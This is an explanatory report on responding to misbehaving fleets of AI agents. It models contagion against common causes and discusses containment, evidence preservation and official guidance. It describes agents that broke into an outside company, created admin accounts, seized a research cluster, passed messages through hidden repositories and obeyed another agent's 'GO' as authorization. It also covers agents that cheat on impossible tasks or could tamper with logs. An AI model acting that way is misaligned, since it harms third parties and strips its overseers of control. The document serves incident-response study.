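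The opposite mistake is to repair the batches and leave the note in the file. In the earlier table of triggers and messages, 3 percent of copies misbehaved with the message alone, compared with 0.1 percent with neither the trigger nor the message. Restoring an older model may not help either, because its copies will open the same file and may be just as susceptible.

### Choosing a repair when both causes are present

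Suppose a fleet has 20 spontaneous failures a day and an R of 0.8. Each spontaneous failure starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures on average, so the fleet has 100 failures a day. Closing all channels would cut that to 20 a day, while halving the spontaneous rate would cut it to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

Closing all channels prevents a share R of the failures, and cutting the spontaneous rate by a fraction f prevents a share f, so closing the channels prevents more failures whenever R is greater than f. But an operator who is unsure of R can predict the effect of cutting the spontaneous rate more reliably, because halving that rate halves the total number of failures for any constant R below 1.

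The cost of each measure also matters. Suppose each failure costs the company $1,000, closing the channels costs $40,000 a day because agents can no longer share honest help, and halving the spontaneous rate costs $5,000 a day in extra checks on the tasks.

| R | Failures a day | Left after closing channels | Left after halving spontaneous rate | Net daily saving from closing | Net daily saving from halving |
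|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 | −$20,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 50 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 100 | $140,000 | $95,000 |

At an R of 0.8, closing the channels prevents more failures, but halving the spontaneous rate saves slightly more money. Above an R of about 0.82, closing the channels saves more, so a small error in estimating R could lead the company to choose the wrong measure. Taking both measures at an R of 0.8 would leave only 10 failures a day. But once the company has halved the spontaneous rate, closing the channels prevents 40 more failures and costs $40,000, so it breaks even.

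The two repairs also take effect at different speeds. Suppose each round of contagion takes a day. If the company closes the channels, failures fall to about 20 the next day, not counting agents that had already read bad advice. If it instead halves the spontaneous rate, earlier failures keep causing new ones, so the daily count falls only to 90, then 82, then 76, and gradually approaches 50. A manager who expected 50 on the first day might abandon a repair that was working.

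These figures assume that repairing the trigger doesn't change R. If the repair also made agents less susceptible and cut R from 0.8 to 0.6, only 25 failures a day would remain.

When R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and halving the spontaneous rate mostly delays the outbreak. At an R of 2, the delay is one round, so the operator has to bring R down.

### Closing channels in part of the fleet

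An operator who doesn't know R can use the first response to measure it. Suppose the fleet works in 50 separate teams, each with its own notes file, and has 100 failures a day. The company closes the file in 25 teams chosen at random. If R is 0.8, failures in those teams should fall from about 50 a day to about 10, while the other teams continue at about 50. If a common cause explains everything, both halves should continue at about 50. When R is below 1 and the failure rate is steady,

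R = 1 − (failure rate in closed teams)/(failure rate in open teams).

Thirty failures in the closed teams and 50 in the open ones would therefore suggest an R of 0.4. A precise estimate may take many days, because a single chain can contain dozens of failures and the count in the open teams will vary widely. But if the failures were independent, a fall from 50 to 10 in the closed teams would almost never happen by chance.

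The test is harder to interpret if the whole fleet shares one file and the company cuts off a random half of the agents. Each note then reaches only half as many readers, so R among the agents still connected falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The isolated half has 10 failures a day and the connected half about 17. Comparing the halves gives the new R of 0.4, which understates the original contagion by half. The company should also compare both halves with the 50 failures a day each had before.

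Failures soon after the closure are weak evidence about the cause, because some agents will already have read the advice. If those agents take a median of 40 minutes to act on it, with a dispersion factor of 2, about 98 percent of these delayed failures will occur within 160 minutes. Alternatively, the company can count only agents that start after the closure. It should also plant a marker in each team's files to check that the agents haven't found another channel.

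The company can repair the trigger in a random half of the closed teams and a random half of the open ones. The response then becomes a two-by-two experiment and can show how many failures needed both causes.

### When to stop everything at once

While the test runs, the open teams have about 40 failures a day that closing their channels would have prevented. That may be acceptable if a failure means a wrong total in a spreadsheet with a backup, but not if agents are breaking into other people's computers. Security teams face a similar choice when deciding whether to let an intruder continue to gather evidence about the attack. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) that such a delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems.

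An operator should stop the whole fleet if one more failure could do serious or irreversible harm, or if the agents can tamper with the logs or with the controls that would stop them. Rapid growth in failures is usually also a reason to stop the fleet before diagnosing the cause. If each failure leads to an average of two more an hour later, 10 failures now lead to 640 new ones in the sixth hour.

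Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Under this rule, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

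OpenAI stopped nearly everything after the alert on July 19. It began to shut down the ExploitGym runs that day. On July 20 it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and blocked the evaluation from running. By July 23 it had locked the weights and reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down. This was the right choice, since agents had already broken into an outside company and taken control of an OpenAI research cluster. But the shutdown removed the channels, the tasks and the model at almost the same time, so the end of the misconduct doesn't show which of them mattered most.

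The operator can recover some of that information by restarting small groups of agents in a sealed environment and randomly varying their tasks and the channels between them. This test begins after the danger has passed, but agents with fresh contexts may behave differently from those in the original incident.

### What to save before a reset

Stopping agents need not destroy evidence, but resetting them often does. The operator should first pause them and save the following:

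| Evidence | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every agent's full context | Finding what each agent received, and starting replays |
| Exact model version and instructions, with a working copy of the weights | Making sure that replays use the same model |
| Sampling settings and the starting values for random numbers | Repeating a run with the same luck |
| Read and write logs, with old versions of shared files | Tracing who wrote a text and who read it |
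| Each machine's clock reading beside a common reference | Putting events on different machines in order |

The saved contexts should include those of agents that behaved well and agents that had no contact with the failed ones, because otherwise there is no comparison group. Storage is rarely a good reason to leave them out, since a thousand contexts of a million tokens each take up about 4 gigabytes as plain text.

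Investigators can easily forget to record how far off each machine's clock is. Suppose copy A writes its advice at 02:00 on a machine whose clock is ten minutes fast, and copy B deletes rows at 02:05 on a machine with the correct time. The logs put the advice at 02:10, after the deletion, which seems to rule out contagion. With a record of the ten-minute difference, investigators could correct the error.

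OpenAI preserved the package store's storage before rebuilding the store in July. It later moved the internal model's weights to restricted storage, so it could still allow replays, and removed the available copies from their original locations.

The agents shouldn't be able to alter the evidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete them require a person's approval.

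### What official guidance recommends

Nelson and colleagues no longer give detailed instructions for handling incidents, because methods change too quickly for a fixed document. They advise responders to look for underlying causes, preserve the origin and integrity of evidence, and balance quick recovery against a fuller investigation. They also recommend checking other potential targets beyond the systems known to be affected. In a fleet, these would include copies that had no contact with the affected ones, since a common cause could trigger them too.

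Their opening examples of incidents all involve an attacker. That could mislead someone investigating agents, because an impossible task has no attacker behind it. Brennen notes that in a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95 percent were unintentional.

The cyber agencies' joint guidance on AI agents came out on May 1, 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as their first on the subject. The agencies warn that one compromised agent can spread harmful plans to others, and that the resulting misbehavior is difficult to attribute and contain. They recommend isolating agents, which suits contagion, and restoring known-good behavior, which suits a faulty update, but they don't explain how an operator can tell which problem they have. The most relevant advice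 is on testing, where they suggest evaluating agents with and without other agents present. An operator could use those tests before any incident to estimate how often isolated agents fail.

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government in August 2026, describe two ways a group of agents can agree on a wrong answer. Agents with the same model may share a blind spot, or agents may conform to one another's answers. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models to address shared blind spots, and blind voting, in which agents answer before they see anyone else's answer, to address conformity. Their chapter on fleets within one organization offers no test for which process produced a particular error, but blind voting could provide one. If the agents still give the same wrong answer when voting blind, conformity isn't needed to explain it.

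Reid and colleagues also list three reasons why investigators may fail to find the agent that caused a harm. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognize, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. In the last case, they attribute the harm to all the participating agents together. They recommend giving every instance its own identifier so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. They also want shutting down an agent to stop any sub-agents it has started. Otherwise, sub-agents could keep carrying messages into a group that the operator believes it has isolated.

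### The remedies OpenAI announced

OpenAI's remedies address both explanations.

| Remedy | Explanation it addresses | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| More isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on shared services | Contagion | Fewer agents receive another agent's output |
| Training agents to distrust unauthorized instructions | Contagion | Agents are less susceptible to messages |
| Rewarding agents that stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken | Common cause | Impossible tasks trigger less misconduct |
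| Discouraging cheating more consistently during training | Common cause | Every copy is less inclined to cheat |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning and pausing them after severe alerts | Both | Agents do less harm and influence fewer others before someone intervenes |

One episode shows why OpenAI wants agents to distrust instructions from strangers. An agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because it had no authorization. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents read about the attack on the board and refused to take part. Training could make such refusals more common and so reduce R, but agents that ignored strangers would also ignore a stranger's warning to stop.

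OpenAI is teaching its models to stop safely at impossible tasks because, it says, faults in its infrastructure and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Safe stopping also covers tasks that nobody has yet recognized as impossible. But it has to be reliable, because if R is above 1, even a few agents that don't stop could start a large outbreak.

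The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that, in tests after the incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The instructions are a shared factor because every copy receives them, and an operator can change them quickly. If the instructions reduced only spontaneous failures, a hundredfold drop in those would cut total failures a hundredfold when R is below 1, but at an R of 2 it would only delay the outbreak by about seven rounds. OpenAI doesn't say whether the instructions also make agents less susceptible to one another's messages.

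Isolation doesn't remove the agents' habit of looking for one another, either. OpenAI believes this habit came from training agents to work together through an official tool, and it still trains and deploys agents that collaborate. Its new sandboxes can close the channels its engineers know about, but the agents may keep looking for new ones.
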